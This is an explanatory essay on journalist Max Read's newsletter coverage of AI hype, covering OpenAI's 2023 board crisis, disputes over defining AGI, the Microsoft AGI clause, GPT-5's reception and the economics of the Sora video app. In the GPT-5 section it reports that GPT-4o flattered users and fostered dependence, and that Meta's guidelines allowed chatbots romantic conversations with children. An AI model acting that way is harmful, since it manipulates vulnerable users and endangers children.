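# Read Max on AI hype, valuations and the AI boom

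## Who writes Read Max and how it approached AI before 2025

Read Max is a newsletter about technology, politics and digital culture that the American journalist Max Read launched in October 2021. Since early 2023 he has used it to question claims by AI companies and their admirers, especially OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Welcome to Read Max*, Read calls the newsletter "highly biased" and lists action movies and conspiracy theories among its subjects alongside AI. He was previously editor-in-chief of the news and gossip site Gawker. He and the executive editor, Tommy Craggs, resigned in July 2015 after business staff took down a story the site had published (Fortune, 2015). That autumn he went to New York magazine to edit a temporary blog about internet culture, according to Adweek's *RD Recap*, and he later tried screenwriting.

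Read Max publishes a free weekly essay on technology and sends paying subscribers a second weekly email of book and film recommendations. After a year it had 926 paying subscribers, worth about $50,000 in annual revenue according to *A year of Read Max*. By October 2025 it had 3,400, according to *Four years of Read Max on Substack*, and in May 2026 Read announced a move from the publishing platform Substack to its rival Patreon. Read acknowledges that institutional chaos in the technology industry brings him subscribers and that a weekly deadline brings out half-formed opinions. In *Why I cover A.I. the way I do* (2023), he admits that he sometimes takes strong positions "just to test their mettle" and often contradicts himself.

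Most of the AI Read writes about is generative AI, software that produces text, images, video or code on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from very large amounts of text which words are likely to follow which. *The Read Max A.I. Reading List* collects explanations of LLMs for lay readers. In one, Murray Shanahan, a scientist at Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind, explains that someone who asks an LLM for the first person on the moon is really asking which words most probably come next, given all that text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, adds that a chatbot also needs a chat window and a fictional character in whose voice the model writes, which together make it feel as if someone is on the other side.

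### Two questions about web3

Read came to AI from the hype cycle around "web3", which was just ending. A hype cycle is a rise in expectations of a technology followed by disappointment. "Web3" is a name both for technologies built on the blockchain (the shared, tamper-resistant record of transactions behind Bitcoin) and for a future internet that users would own. The crypto critic Molly White had watched earlier rounds of excitement about cryptocurrency go by. In *Is web3 bullshit?*, White (2022) recalled that the promise to fix the web caught her attention this time.

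Read had used the same title in December 2021. *Is web3 bullshit?* split the debate into two questions: whether the blockchain can do anything that existing technology cannot do, or do it better, and whether it will become the architecture of the internet or make the companies built on it powerful. Believers such as the investor Chris Dixon answered yes to both, and critics such as the programmer Stephen Diehl answered no to both. The writer Steve Randy Waldman split his answers, arguing that crypto had many new uses but would not last in the form its promoters imagined. Read leaned towards the opposite view, that it offered little new technically but was likely to matter anyway because of the money and culture behind it. He argued that the quality of a technology does not reliably decide whether it succeeds, so anyone assessing it has to look at who sponsors it and who gets rich.

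He also objected that web3's promoters treated every doubter as someone betting on a fall in price. "Why do I have to bet at all?!" he wrote. He wanted to be able to question a technology's culture, values and backers without making a forecast. That is reasonable, though it is also hard to prove a critic wrong if he makes no forecast.

When he did lean towards a forecast, it turned out badly by his own later account. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, he described web3 as a "fever dream that just collapsed". Given that collapse, he wanted a prominent believer in AI to explain why the AI industry's promise to transform the world was true when crypto's had not been, and why anyone should trust it so soon afterwards. His question concerns the record of the people making the promises and is little help in judging what a language model can do. Read himself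 had supplied part of the believers' answer two years earlier.

### Seven questions about AI

In early 2023, Read (2023) set out a research programme in *Seven questions to ask about A.I.* He described the AI craze as roughly the inverse of the web3 craze. Web3 had a fairly specific vision of the future but no product that an ordinary person could try and be convinced by, while AI had products that impressed people at once but no shared idea of where they would lead. A believer can therefore answer the first of the two web3 questions by pointing out that ChatGPT visibly does something, but this doesn't answer the second, about money and power.

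Read first asked what AI is. The term covered image generators, the facial-recognition systems that bureaucracies had been installing for years, and talking computers that think and feel, and he wanted writers to specify which they meant. Next he asked how it works. Developers liked to present a model's choices as unknowable "magic", and Read thought that understanding the mechanism better would make it harder to attribute mysterious motives to the output. He also asked why people were suddenly excited. The reason might be only that journalists and other non-specialists could now try the software themselves, but he wanted to know why earlier advances had caused less excitement.

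The fourth question concerned the scene around AI development. Read had judged web3 largely by its scene, a method he calls "vibes-based assessment", and he proposed to do the same for AI, with some dread of reading LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI. Of the seven questions, this is the weakest test of the technology, because tiresome people can build things that work. Read's own distinction between merit and success is a reason to judge the technology separately from its scene.

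He had almost nothing to report on who makes money from AI, or how. The paragraph under that heading is a complaint about Altman, who had turned a failed start-up into a reputation as a young genius. He was more concrete about who is exploited, asking how many people sort and label the data behind an apparently automatic system, what they earn, how much energy the machines use and who will lose a job. The last question was whether AI is "bullshit". Besides success and fraud, he considered the possibility that AI might change the world by making everything "harder, cruder, and more suspicious". Someone can hold that view and still think the technology is powerful.

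### What an outsider could check

By the spring of 2023 Read had an explanation for the AI hype, which opens the Read Max reading list. "Genuinely astonishing breakthroughs" in language models had arrived just as venture capitalists and online promoters needed something new to sell. He attributed the hype to this technological development and "the end of low interest rates". While rates were near zero, safe assets paid little and investors put money into speculative ventures, including crypto. When rates rose, crypto sank and its promoters looked for another story. Read thought this produced many impossible promises and apocalyptic visions on top of a real advance. His account explains why promoters wanted a new story better than it explains where the money came from, since higher rates should have made AI start-ups harder to fund too.

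Read complained most often about secrecy. Microsoft researchers had written that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could reasonably count as an early version of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually taken to mean a system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can. (Read disputes that the term has a usable meaning.) He remarked that they could have reported the same impressive test results without mentioning AGI, but would have reached a smaller audience. A doctoral student who tried to repeat some of the experiments said the paper was not reproducible. Read added that this did not make it wrong.

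A test by the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati shows why disclosure mattered. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30 percent of a set of puzzles, up from about 5 percent for its predecessor. Kambhampati suspected that the puzzles, which were public, were in the training data. When a collaborator disguised them by replacing the key words with unrelated ones, the score fell to about 3 percent. That looks much more like recall than planning, but only OpenAI knew what was in the data. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also objected when OpenAI withdrew a model called Codex with less than a week's notice, because studies that relied on it became impossible to repeat. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, so the scores are of historical interest, but the complaint about secrecy is still relevant because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

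Read does not claim the expertise to judge technical disputes about AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had likened ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that fills its gaps with plausible guesses. Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind objected that language models can learn general strategies that work on truly new examples, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière said the comparison gave only a satisfying illusion of understanding. Read liked Chiang's essay but wrote that he was "not really in a position to referee this dispute". When he reports that a model cannot do something, the claim is only as reliable as the researcher he got it from. When he writes about investors, executives and the press, he can draw on two decades of watching them.

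### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), the board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he quit within hours. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered both men jobs. About 90 percent of the staff, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Altman got his job back late on Tuesday, and all but one of the directors who had fired him left the board.

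Read wrote 5,700 words about these events in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* while insisting that they were not important. He pointed out that OpenAI had never made a profit and might never make one, that many other companies had similar technology, and that its expected growth rested on untested assumptions. He thought Altman had a real talent for being liked by important people but no record of running a sustainable business.

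His explanation of the crisis starts with OpenAI's structure. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit to build AGI safely. In 2019, it said that donations could not cover the cost of computing power and staff, and set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. The nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft then invested $1 billion. Read observed that anyone who has worked at a nonprofit knows the biggest donor tends to set its direction, and that OpenAI's biggest donor was a software company expecting its money back.

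The second strain was cultural. OpenAI wanted to build a superintelligence before anyone else did but also thought that one might destroy the world, so it attracted some people who cared mostly about building it and others who cared mostly about the danger. For years this cost investors nothing. Once language models began to look like a way to save on labour, caution could keep investors from a payout, and "something has to give." Altman's drive for growth and control, which Read calls "founder brain", would delight a shareholder but alarm a director charged with preventing a dangerous machine.

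This is more convincing on why such a company would break than on why it broke that week. Read's summary says the firing was apparently about safety, but his own timeline includes a denial from Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, that the board had acted over any specific disagreement on safety. Read also concedes later that nobody outside knew what the lack of candour had been. Altman was still being accused of dishonesty in April 2026, when Mother Jones (2026) reported that some of his former colleagues considered him a pathological liar.

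A week later came a shorter essay, *The end of business-class A.I. doomerism*. "Doomerism" is the belief that AI may wipe out humanity, a danger its adherents call existential risk or x-risk. The title might suggest that Read thought the belief itself was finished. Read (2023) in fact predicted something narrower, that investors and executives would mostly stop voicing it in public. Whether or not they believed it, he argued, it had been useful to them:

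- It advertised the product, since software that could end the world must be able to do wonders for a business.
- It helped to recruit researchers who believed in the risk.
- It drew attention from specific, present harms to a vague and distant one.
- It supported calls for regulation that would protect established companies.

The crisis had shown that some people at OpenAI meant it, enough to put an investment at risk.

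None of this bears on whether the danger is real. People can profit from saying something true, and Read's second reason depends on some researchers being sincere. He thinks existential risk is speculation rather than science, but here he asserts this more than he argues for it.

He expected the talk to grow quieter but not stop, because it could still help with regulation. He also expected companies to release models more often, which he welcomed. He thought people who had played with ChatGPT would find it harder to fear, and that as the harms turned out to be "familiar and prosaic", the apocalyptic kind would fade from public attention. The report in Mother Jones fits this poorly. It described OpenAI as reportedly building technology the company itself fears, and cited news that it would give its next model only to a select group of businesses. Read was writing about the medium term, though,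 and may have had less than two and a half years in mind. The first of his four reasons could also have led a reader to expect the frightening talk to return.

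## What AI companies and insiders say about AGI

In March 2025 Read published two newsletters, a week apart, about journalists who repeated what AI insiders told them about AGI. The first, *The AI backlash backlash*, responded to several prominent columnists who thought critics were dismissing AI too easily, a position Read called the backlash to the backlash. He partly agreed with them. "Smug wholesale dismissiveness" of AI on social media annoyed him, and he accepted that models had become more reliable since 2022 and that many people with no stake in the industry found them useful. But he wanted journalists to stop using the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

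### The columnists' case

Casey Newton made the fullest argument in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in his technology newsletter Platformer in December 2024. He divided critics into people who think AI "is fake and sucks" and people who think it is real and dangerous, and sided with the second group. He pointed out that 300 million people used ChatGPT every week, and that AI had reproduced the lost voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS. His best argument was that AI keeps improving. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published prompts that made earlier GPT models give absurd answers, and GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Newton wrote that critics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers improved them.

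Marcus replied that developers train new models on the examples he publishes, and that the models often still miss slight variations. That is a fair worry about any single prompt, but it is weak evidence of how capable models will become, and they have improved a great deal since. Newton's division into two camps is easier to fault. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted a response by the writer Benjamin Riley, who called the division misleading and counted at least nine kinds of sceptic. Riley put Willison among the technical sceptics, who enjoy finding a model's deficiencies but also think its abilities are worth understanding (Willison, 2024).

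The political forecaster Nate Silver made a narrower criticism in a January 2025 post that Read quotes, calling the American left "totally out to lunch" on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had tweeted about AI once, in passing, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had tweeted about it once, in connection with deepfakes. Silver's complaint is that the left gives AI too little attention, which would hold even if AI turned out to be only moderately important.

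In "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI. Klein said "person after person" from AI labs and government had told him AGI was close. According to CJR, his sources expected it in two to three years. He worried that nobody was prepared, or even knew what preparing would involve.

He was more specific a few days later in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025). The economist Tyler Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for AGI and suggested layoffs as an early step. Klein answered that the government would first have to decide what it wanted the AI to do. If AI proposed many more promising drugs, for example, testing would become the bottleneck, and researchers would need more laboratory animals and human volunteers. This is a better argument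 than the one from his sources because it doesn't depend on a date. It is also close to Read's view that existing institutions shape what a technology does.

Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the same paper and Newton's podcast partner, gave three reasons for taking AI progress more seriously: insiders' predictions, increasingly powerful models, and the idea that preparing too much is better than preparing too little. Read thought each reason was defensible, but none convinced him. The argument for preparing depends on what people would have to give up to prepare and which future they are preparing for.

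Read also wondered whom the columnists were answering, since Klein named nobody and Silver seemed to be responding to two tweets. Read told CJR that journalists had not been underestimating AI, because the best-known technology columnists at the biggest papers were believers and the Times had driven much of the latest hype.

### Five objections to the term

People inside the industry had been whispering about AGI for years, and Read thought even the smartest of them no longer had much credibility on timelines. Marcus similarly complained that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was always hinting that AGI was two or three years away. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed with Klein that AGI would matter a lot when it came and disputed only that it was imminent.

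The insiders seem sincere. In December 2024 an article at Nieman Lab, a site about the future of journalism, reported that many people at AI companies expected AGI within two years. It quoted Helen Toner, formerly of OpenAI's board, who had told the Senate that AGI was "an entirely serious goal". Those two years are now up, and in the autumn of 2026 broadcasters were still describing AGI as something companies were racing to build. Showing that the forecast was wrong would require an agreed definition of AGI, and Read denies that there is one. If he is right, the insiders' forecasts can't be checked, which is reason enough not to rely on them.

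Read's second objection is that the usual definition of AGI, a machine that can do almost any cognitive task a human can do, is a tautology, because "cognitive task" is no clearer than "intelligence". Buchanan and Roose both relied on this definition. It isn't strictly a tautology, since it excludes a machine that fails at half of what people do with their minds, but it is vague. It doesn't specify which tasks count, how well the machine must do them, or how many failures "almost" allows.

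He also objected that people use "AGI" for events as different as a science-fiction singularity, a particularly powerful new LLM and a future upheaval in the labour market. Evidence that one of these is near may not be evidence that the others are, and they call for different responses. More generous unemployment insurance would help people who lose office jobs, but it would do nothing about a superintelligence that nobody can control. This is probably his most useful objection, since any reader can apply it by asking which event a speaker means.

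AGI is still loosely defined. KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), a notice for a radio programme, contrasts AI that can find a recipe with AGI that can write its own, draft a contract and "drive the car". By then chatbots had been writing recipes for almost four years, and the software that steers a robotaxi can't draft a contract. Read told CJR he hoped to leave the concept of AGI "in the rearview mirror", but eighteen months later Roose had a bestseller called *The AGI Chronicles*.

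The fourth objection is about money. Journalists who imply that an economically transformative technology is imminent help AI companies raise funds, Read told CJR. He thought this mattered more for AI than for earlier internet software. Facebook's success depended on whether users signed up, whereas a small number of executives, politicians and investors will decide whether AI replaces workers, and journalists still have some influence over them. As with existential risk, a prediction isn't wrong just because companies profit from it. Money also doesn't fully explain such talk. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) describes technology billionaires who have been fighting for a decade or more over whether AI could escape human control, starting well before anyone had a chatbot to sell.

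Read objected most to the "teleology" of the term. It reduces a process already under way to a single moment, so that people wait anxiously for "a kind of eschatological product announcement" and pay less attention to what AI is doing now. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly says that governments can use the race to AGI as an excuse to do nothing about the effects of current systems.

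Roose gave an example a week later. He wrote that when someone announced AGI, people would argue about whether it was real, but that this mostly wouldn't matter, because humans would be losing "our monopoly on human-level intelligence". Read called this a sleight of hand, because Roose had begun with a product that a company could announce and ended with a metaphor for a world full of powerful AI, which Read thought had already begun to arrive. Roose could reply that his claim was about the systems and holds without the word "AGI". Klein came close to showing this in his talk with Cowen. He imagined having "something we're willing to call AGI" in 2028, applied it to a reform of foreign aid, and concluded that the AGI wasn't really doing anything in the example, because the reform depended on a coherent idea of what aid is for. Still, Read's objection to the single moment is no reason to expect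 slow change, since a continuous process can also be very fast.

### The Microsoft clause

Read's best example was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) observed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that companies signing such an agreement need a more concrete definition than the charter's.

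In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had agreed the year before to a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems with the "capability" to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The number makes some sense because those investors' returns were capped, and at that point the company would be able to pay them everything it owed. OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" to decide whether the company had met this standard.

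Read was amused that AGI had gone from a "rapturous technosingularity" to a profit target. He counted the target among the few verifiable definitions of AGI, but the capability to earn $100 billion is harder to verify than actual earnings. The Information noted that OpenAI and Microsoft might disagree about whether existing technology already had that capability. Read also argued that loose talk of AGI in the press could benefit Altman, since OpenAI could break with Microsoft once its board declared AGI. This is somewhat plausible because the board had discretion over the declaration. But a newspaper column would have been poor evidence of $100 billion in potential profits, and Microsoft could have challenged the declaration in court.

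According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft still feared that OpenAI, which alone could decide the question, might declare AGI prematurely. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The new agreement also reduced what Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration, letting it keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose access to confidential research methods, which was due to expire by 2030 anyway.

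In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but it no longer seemed to matter after OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on April 27. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both took the new terms to mean that the AGI clause was gone.

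So two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally used calendar dates. That is good evidence for Read's view that the ordinary meaning of AGI is too loose to settle a dispute. It is weaker evidence that the idea is empty, because the companies also had commercial reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in the company.

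### Whether anyone can measure it

Read found the definition from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, the most sensible. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". The world economy has lately grown by about 3 percent a year. Read thought economic growth was a funny way to think about intelligence but liked that it was measurable.

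However, growth comes after people adopt a technology and depends on more than what the technology can do. Software might be able to do most office work while laws, habits and electricity shortages held growth down. Nadella also had an interest in a demanding definition, since his company stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared AGI. Read usually asks who profits from a definition but didn't ask that about Nadella's.

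Read wrote in his newsletter that there is no universal test for AGI and could not be one, because intelligence is a "socio-cultural concept" whose meaning shifts with science and politics. He made a weaker claim to CJR, saying that no consistent definition is both widely accepted and measurable.

Published attempts to score AGI count against the stronger version. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how they compare with skilled adults. They placed ChatGPT at the lowest level of general systems, which they called "emerging". In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a well-educated adult as the standard and gave equal weight to ten broad abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in August 2025,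 scored a little under 60 percent. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a weakness that a test of factual knowledge would not reveal.

Someone who picks a definition can therefore measure AGI, but people don't agree on which definition to pick. The equal weights are a choice, and a researcher who gave memory more weight would get a different number. Read is right that such choices are social, but so are the choices behind the unemployment rate, and economists still learn something from it.

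His weaker claim holds up, but it has no bearing on what the models can do. Read accepts this. He told CJR that a writer can drop the term "without saying that AI doesn't work, that it's not powerful". If Klein or Roose replaced "AGI" with a list of tasks, a standard of reliability and a date, their forecasts might turn out right or wrong, and the five objections wouldn't help anyone guess which. Read would need evidence about the systems for that. He instead offers a comparison with the printing press, from an article by the political scientist Henry Farrell and coauthors, who treat large models as a way to store and query human knowledge. This is a sensible account of where a model's knowledge comes from, but it sets no obvious limit on what a model could do with that knowledge.

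### Deep Research and a story about grief

Read also attributes some of the renewed enthusiasm of early 2025 to the format of what the models produced. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI had all released tools that search the web and write long reports, often showing their reasoning step by step. Klein told Buchanan that he had asked OpenAI's version, Deep Research, for a report on the tension between the American constitutional system and polarized parties. Within minutes he got a report he rated "at least the median" of what his past teams could have produced in days.

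Read answered by citing Arvind Narayanan, who said that early chatbot users were so impressed by fluent conversation that they overlooked the limitations, and that Deep Research users were now overlooking how hard it is to check the facts in a ten-page paper. In a footnote, Read added that the technology "has a way of making people think like bosses", noting that Klein's first thought was of a machine that could replace the people who work for him.

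The warning about format is sound, but it doesn't show that Klein was wrong. Klein has commissioned a lot of research and knows what a median report looks like. On the other hand, he was judging a single report whose author he knew, and he didn't say that anyone had checked it. Read had no error rate to offer either, only the cautions of Narayanan and two bloggers. To settle it, someone would have to check a batch of such reports against human ones without knowing which were which. Read also weakens his own explanation when he concedes in the same essay that the models had become more dependable and that their citations made answers easier to verify. Users may have been impressed by the format and by a real improvement at once. (He also thought that progress was slowing, a claim that belongs with his account of the hype cycles.)

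The other example is a short story of about 1,200 words that Altman posted on March 11, 2025. He had asked an unreleased model for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making. Altman said it was the first time something written by AI had really struck him and that the model "got the vibe of metafiction so right". The novelist Jeanette Winterson called the story "beautiful and moving". In ArtReview's *Sam Altman’s AI Short Story, Reviewed*, Michelle Santiago Cortés found mixed metaphors and dead-end allegories in prose designed to seem writerly.

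Read's opinion fell between theirs. He disliked the sentimentality and phrases such as "constraints humming like a server farm at midnight", but he thought the story held together and had some nice metaphors, at least one of them borrowed from Nabokov. He would have been impressed if a 19-year-old had written it. He quotes the scholar Ezra Feldman, who admired the clause "grief, as I've learned, is a delta" but disagreed with Altman about the vibe. Feldman said good metafiction makes readers wonder whether they too might be inside someone's story, and he found no such philosophical urgency here. By his account, Altman had responded to the outward signs of a genre. The parallel with Deep Research is limited, because readers can check a report against the facts, whereas style is a large part of what they judge in a story.

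Read concluded that people should write more literary criticism of what LLMs produce. He recognized that total scorn might be the right political strategy for writers who fear for their jobs. He also has a grievance of his own because, he told CJR, Vox Media's lawyers refused his request to leave one of his articles out of the company's licensing deal with OpenAI. Even so, he wanted critics to ask why a generated text works or fails, who its author is, and how that author relates to it. Read suggested treating everything an LLM produces as a kind of fiction that deserves close reading, because a chatbot's text comes in the voice of a character and relates only indirectly to fact. He hoped this would make the models seem more ordinary. He argued that the better people understand them, the easier it becomes to put them under democratic control and stop treating them as "private oracles to which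 we submit".

His proposal suits a chatbot's conversation, where much of the persuasion comes from the character, better than it suits computer code, which a programmer can run to see whether it works.

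## What products and revenue show about the AI business

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI announced that Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, would run its business and operations. Simo had earlier helped Facebook work out how to put advertisements into its news feed. In *The A.I. girlfriend industry*, Read wrote that she was an odd choice for a company trying to create a superintelligence, but just right for one that needed to make a popular, money-losing product profitable.

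Read expected OpenAI to follow the "Facebook playbook": get people to spend a lot of time with the software, mine their data, and use the data to target ads. OpenAI was well into the first step, since hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT every week. Read imagined that it could then put sponsors in or around the answers, much like Google. Anthropic had once altered its chatbot, Claude, so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and Read suggested picturing Coke Zero in place of the bridge. He also imagined a model closer to Facebook, in which people would come for the company of an AI friend, therapist or girlfriend and the owner would sell advertising around the relationship. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had recently said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15.

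Read admitted that he had "no idea" whether OpenAI had taken any concrete steps towards this. His evidence was Simo's appointment and Altman's fondness for comparing ChatGPT to *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. He also didn't know how many people would want such a companion, and he distrusted predictions that most would, because Facebook preferred that story. The appointment is decent evidence that OpenAI wanted to sell ads, since companies tend to hire executives for their experience. It doesn't show that OpenAI had given up on AGI, because ads could help pay for the research.

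### GPT-5 and the business of dependence

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. Read found this convincing, but in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, published that August, he used the phrase as a criticism. He argued that AI was also normal by the standards of Silicon Valley, where companies have long made money from people who can't put their products down.

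Read began with GPT-5, which had just come out. It had long been rumoured to be the model that would reach AGI or come close, but Read saw "a pretty normal upgrade". Many users were bored or annoyed, much as Facebook users are after a redesign. Others grieved for the older GPT-4o, which had flattered people more. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, someone credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On a forum for people with AI soulmates, one user said talking to the new model felt like talking to "a taxidermy of him". OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again.

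Read took his diagnosis from the writer Kelly Hayes, who calls "fostering dependence" a normal business practice in Silicon Valley. Meta holds on to people to sell their attention to advertisers, and OpenAI does so to sell them subscriptions. OpenAI had said that it did not measure success by time spent and had added reminders to take a break, but Read pointed out that TikTok and Instagram have them too.

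Read's harshest evidence was an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Reuters had published parts of the document, and Meta said it was revising it. Read thought it was easy to see how the Facebook of 2015 had become a company that would allow this.

The document is strong evidence about Meta but doesn't cover OpenAI's rules. GPT-5's reception is harder to interpret. OpenAI released a less flattering model, which a company set on making users dependent would have had good reason not to do. It then brought back the old model when users complained, which fits Read's account better. Posts on forums for people with AI partners also can't show what share of ChatGPT's users feel this way.

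Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" for a technology that people can control and whose effects spread at the pace of institutions, while Read uses it for a way of making money. He thought the most obvious evidence was that every dominant social-media company was training its own models and evidently believed they suited its existing business. That belief may well be right, but it doesn't show that AI is normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because a company can sell a very unusual technology through an ordinary business.

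There is also a good case that people underrated GPT-5, and that the disappointment at its launch was a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, including GPT-4o and o3, so regular users noticed only the improvement over those. But GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale. In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, published in February 2026, Read still called the release disappointing, but he also wrote that AI had advanced "by basically any metric" and mentioned impressive test results for a successor, GPT-5.2.

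### Sora and the cost of a clip

OpenAI launched a video app called Sora in September 2025. A user typed a description, waited five or ten minutes and got a short, realistic video, which appeared in a feed like TikTok's. Users could also let friends put their faces in videos. In *Can OpenAI build a social network?*, published that October, Read argued that the feed was the important part of Sora. Other companies already had video generators of similar quality, but OpenAI had so far sold AI as a chatbot and was now trying social media.

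Read attributed this to the gap between OpenAI's revenue and Meta's. OpenAI expected about $12.7 billion in 2025, and Altman had just said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Meta had taken in $164 billion the year before, and Read thought it was not far ahead in users. He wrote that OpenAI might have been content to sell subscriptions if ChatGPT had grown more slowly, but that with so many people using it for free, investors were bound to think about ads.

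Read wrote that 99.75 percent of those 800 million people did not pay, which is almost certainly wrong because it would leave only two million subscribers. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, or $200 for the top plan. Two million people paying $20 a month would bring in $480 million a year, and even at $200 they would bring in only $4.8 billion. To get half of its $12.7 billion from $20 subscriptions, OpenAI would have needed about 26 million subscribers, or 3 percent of its users. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) gave an estimate that over 90 percent of some 700 million users had the free version, which allows for up to 70 million subscribers. Read's argument still holds, since the great majority of users paid nothing.

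Much of the revenue gap between Meta and OpenAI that Read attributed to the business model is a difference in size. Meta's revenue was about 13 times what OpenAI expected to make, but Meta also has far more users. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts Instagram alone at 3 billion monthly users. Divided among 3 billion people, Meta's revenue comes to about $55 each, against about $16 for each weekly ChatGPT user, though the monthly and weekly counts are not quite comparable.

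Read doubted that the plan would work, citing Sora's unit economics, or what a company earns and spends on each additional user or item. Instagram and TikTok users make videos at their own expense, and the platforms pay almost nothing to store and show one more. OpenAI generates every Sora video on its own computers, so it pays an inference cost, the cost of running a trained model, for each one.

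Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated that a ten-second clip cost OpenAI about $1.30. The calculation, which Windows Central quotes from Forbes, assumes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models, at just under $2 an hour. OpenAI charged software developers $1 for such a clip, so either the estimate was a little high or OpenAI was selling at a loss.

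Estimates of Sora's total cost differ much more. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* relayed Forbes's figure of roughly $15 million a day. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* later put the loss at about $1 million a day and peak daily users at about a million. At $1.30 per clip, $15 million would pay for more than 11 million clips a day, or 11 for every one of those users, many of whom presumably came only to watch. The lower figure is easier to believe. Sora was expensive for its size, but probably not nearly as expensive as the higher figure suggests.

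A cost of $1.30 per clip doesn't have to ruin a video app, because OpenAI pays it once and any number of people can watch the result. If advertisers paid half a cent per view, a clip would cover its cost after 260 views. But Read noticed that people liked Sora more for making videos, especially of themselves and their friends, than for watching the feed, and most videos of that kind will never have 260 viewers.

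### What happened to Sora and to advertising

Read thought Sora might either turn OpenAI into another giant platform funded by targeted ads or prove to be a failed attempt to become the next Meta, "rebuffed by the economic logic of the tech itself".

Sora soon reached the top of the App Store, but interest fell quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites data showing that new downloads fell 32 percent from November to December, when most apps do well. According to Sacra, monthly downloads fell from 3.3 million in November to about a million by February. OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close the app. It stopped selling video generation to developers on September 24, according to Magic Hour's *Sora 2 pricing*.

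OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs, according to *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power and that OpenAI was prioritizing products for businesses. Before announcing the shutdown, OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's computing capacity to a new model for coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed a model that would make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided it would cost too much to train.

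This is close to the second future, and Read deserves credit for seeing the cost problem within days of the launch. Sacra also blames Instagram and TikTok, where people were already watching AI videos. A larger audience might have made the cost bearable. The chip shortage mattered too, because even a profitable Sora might have lost its share of chips if coding earned more from the same hardware.

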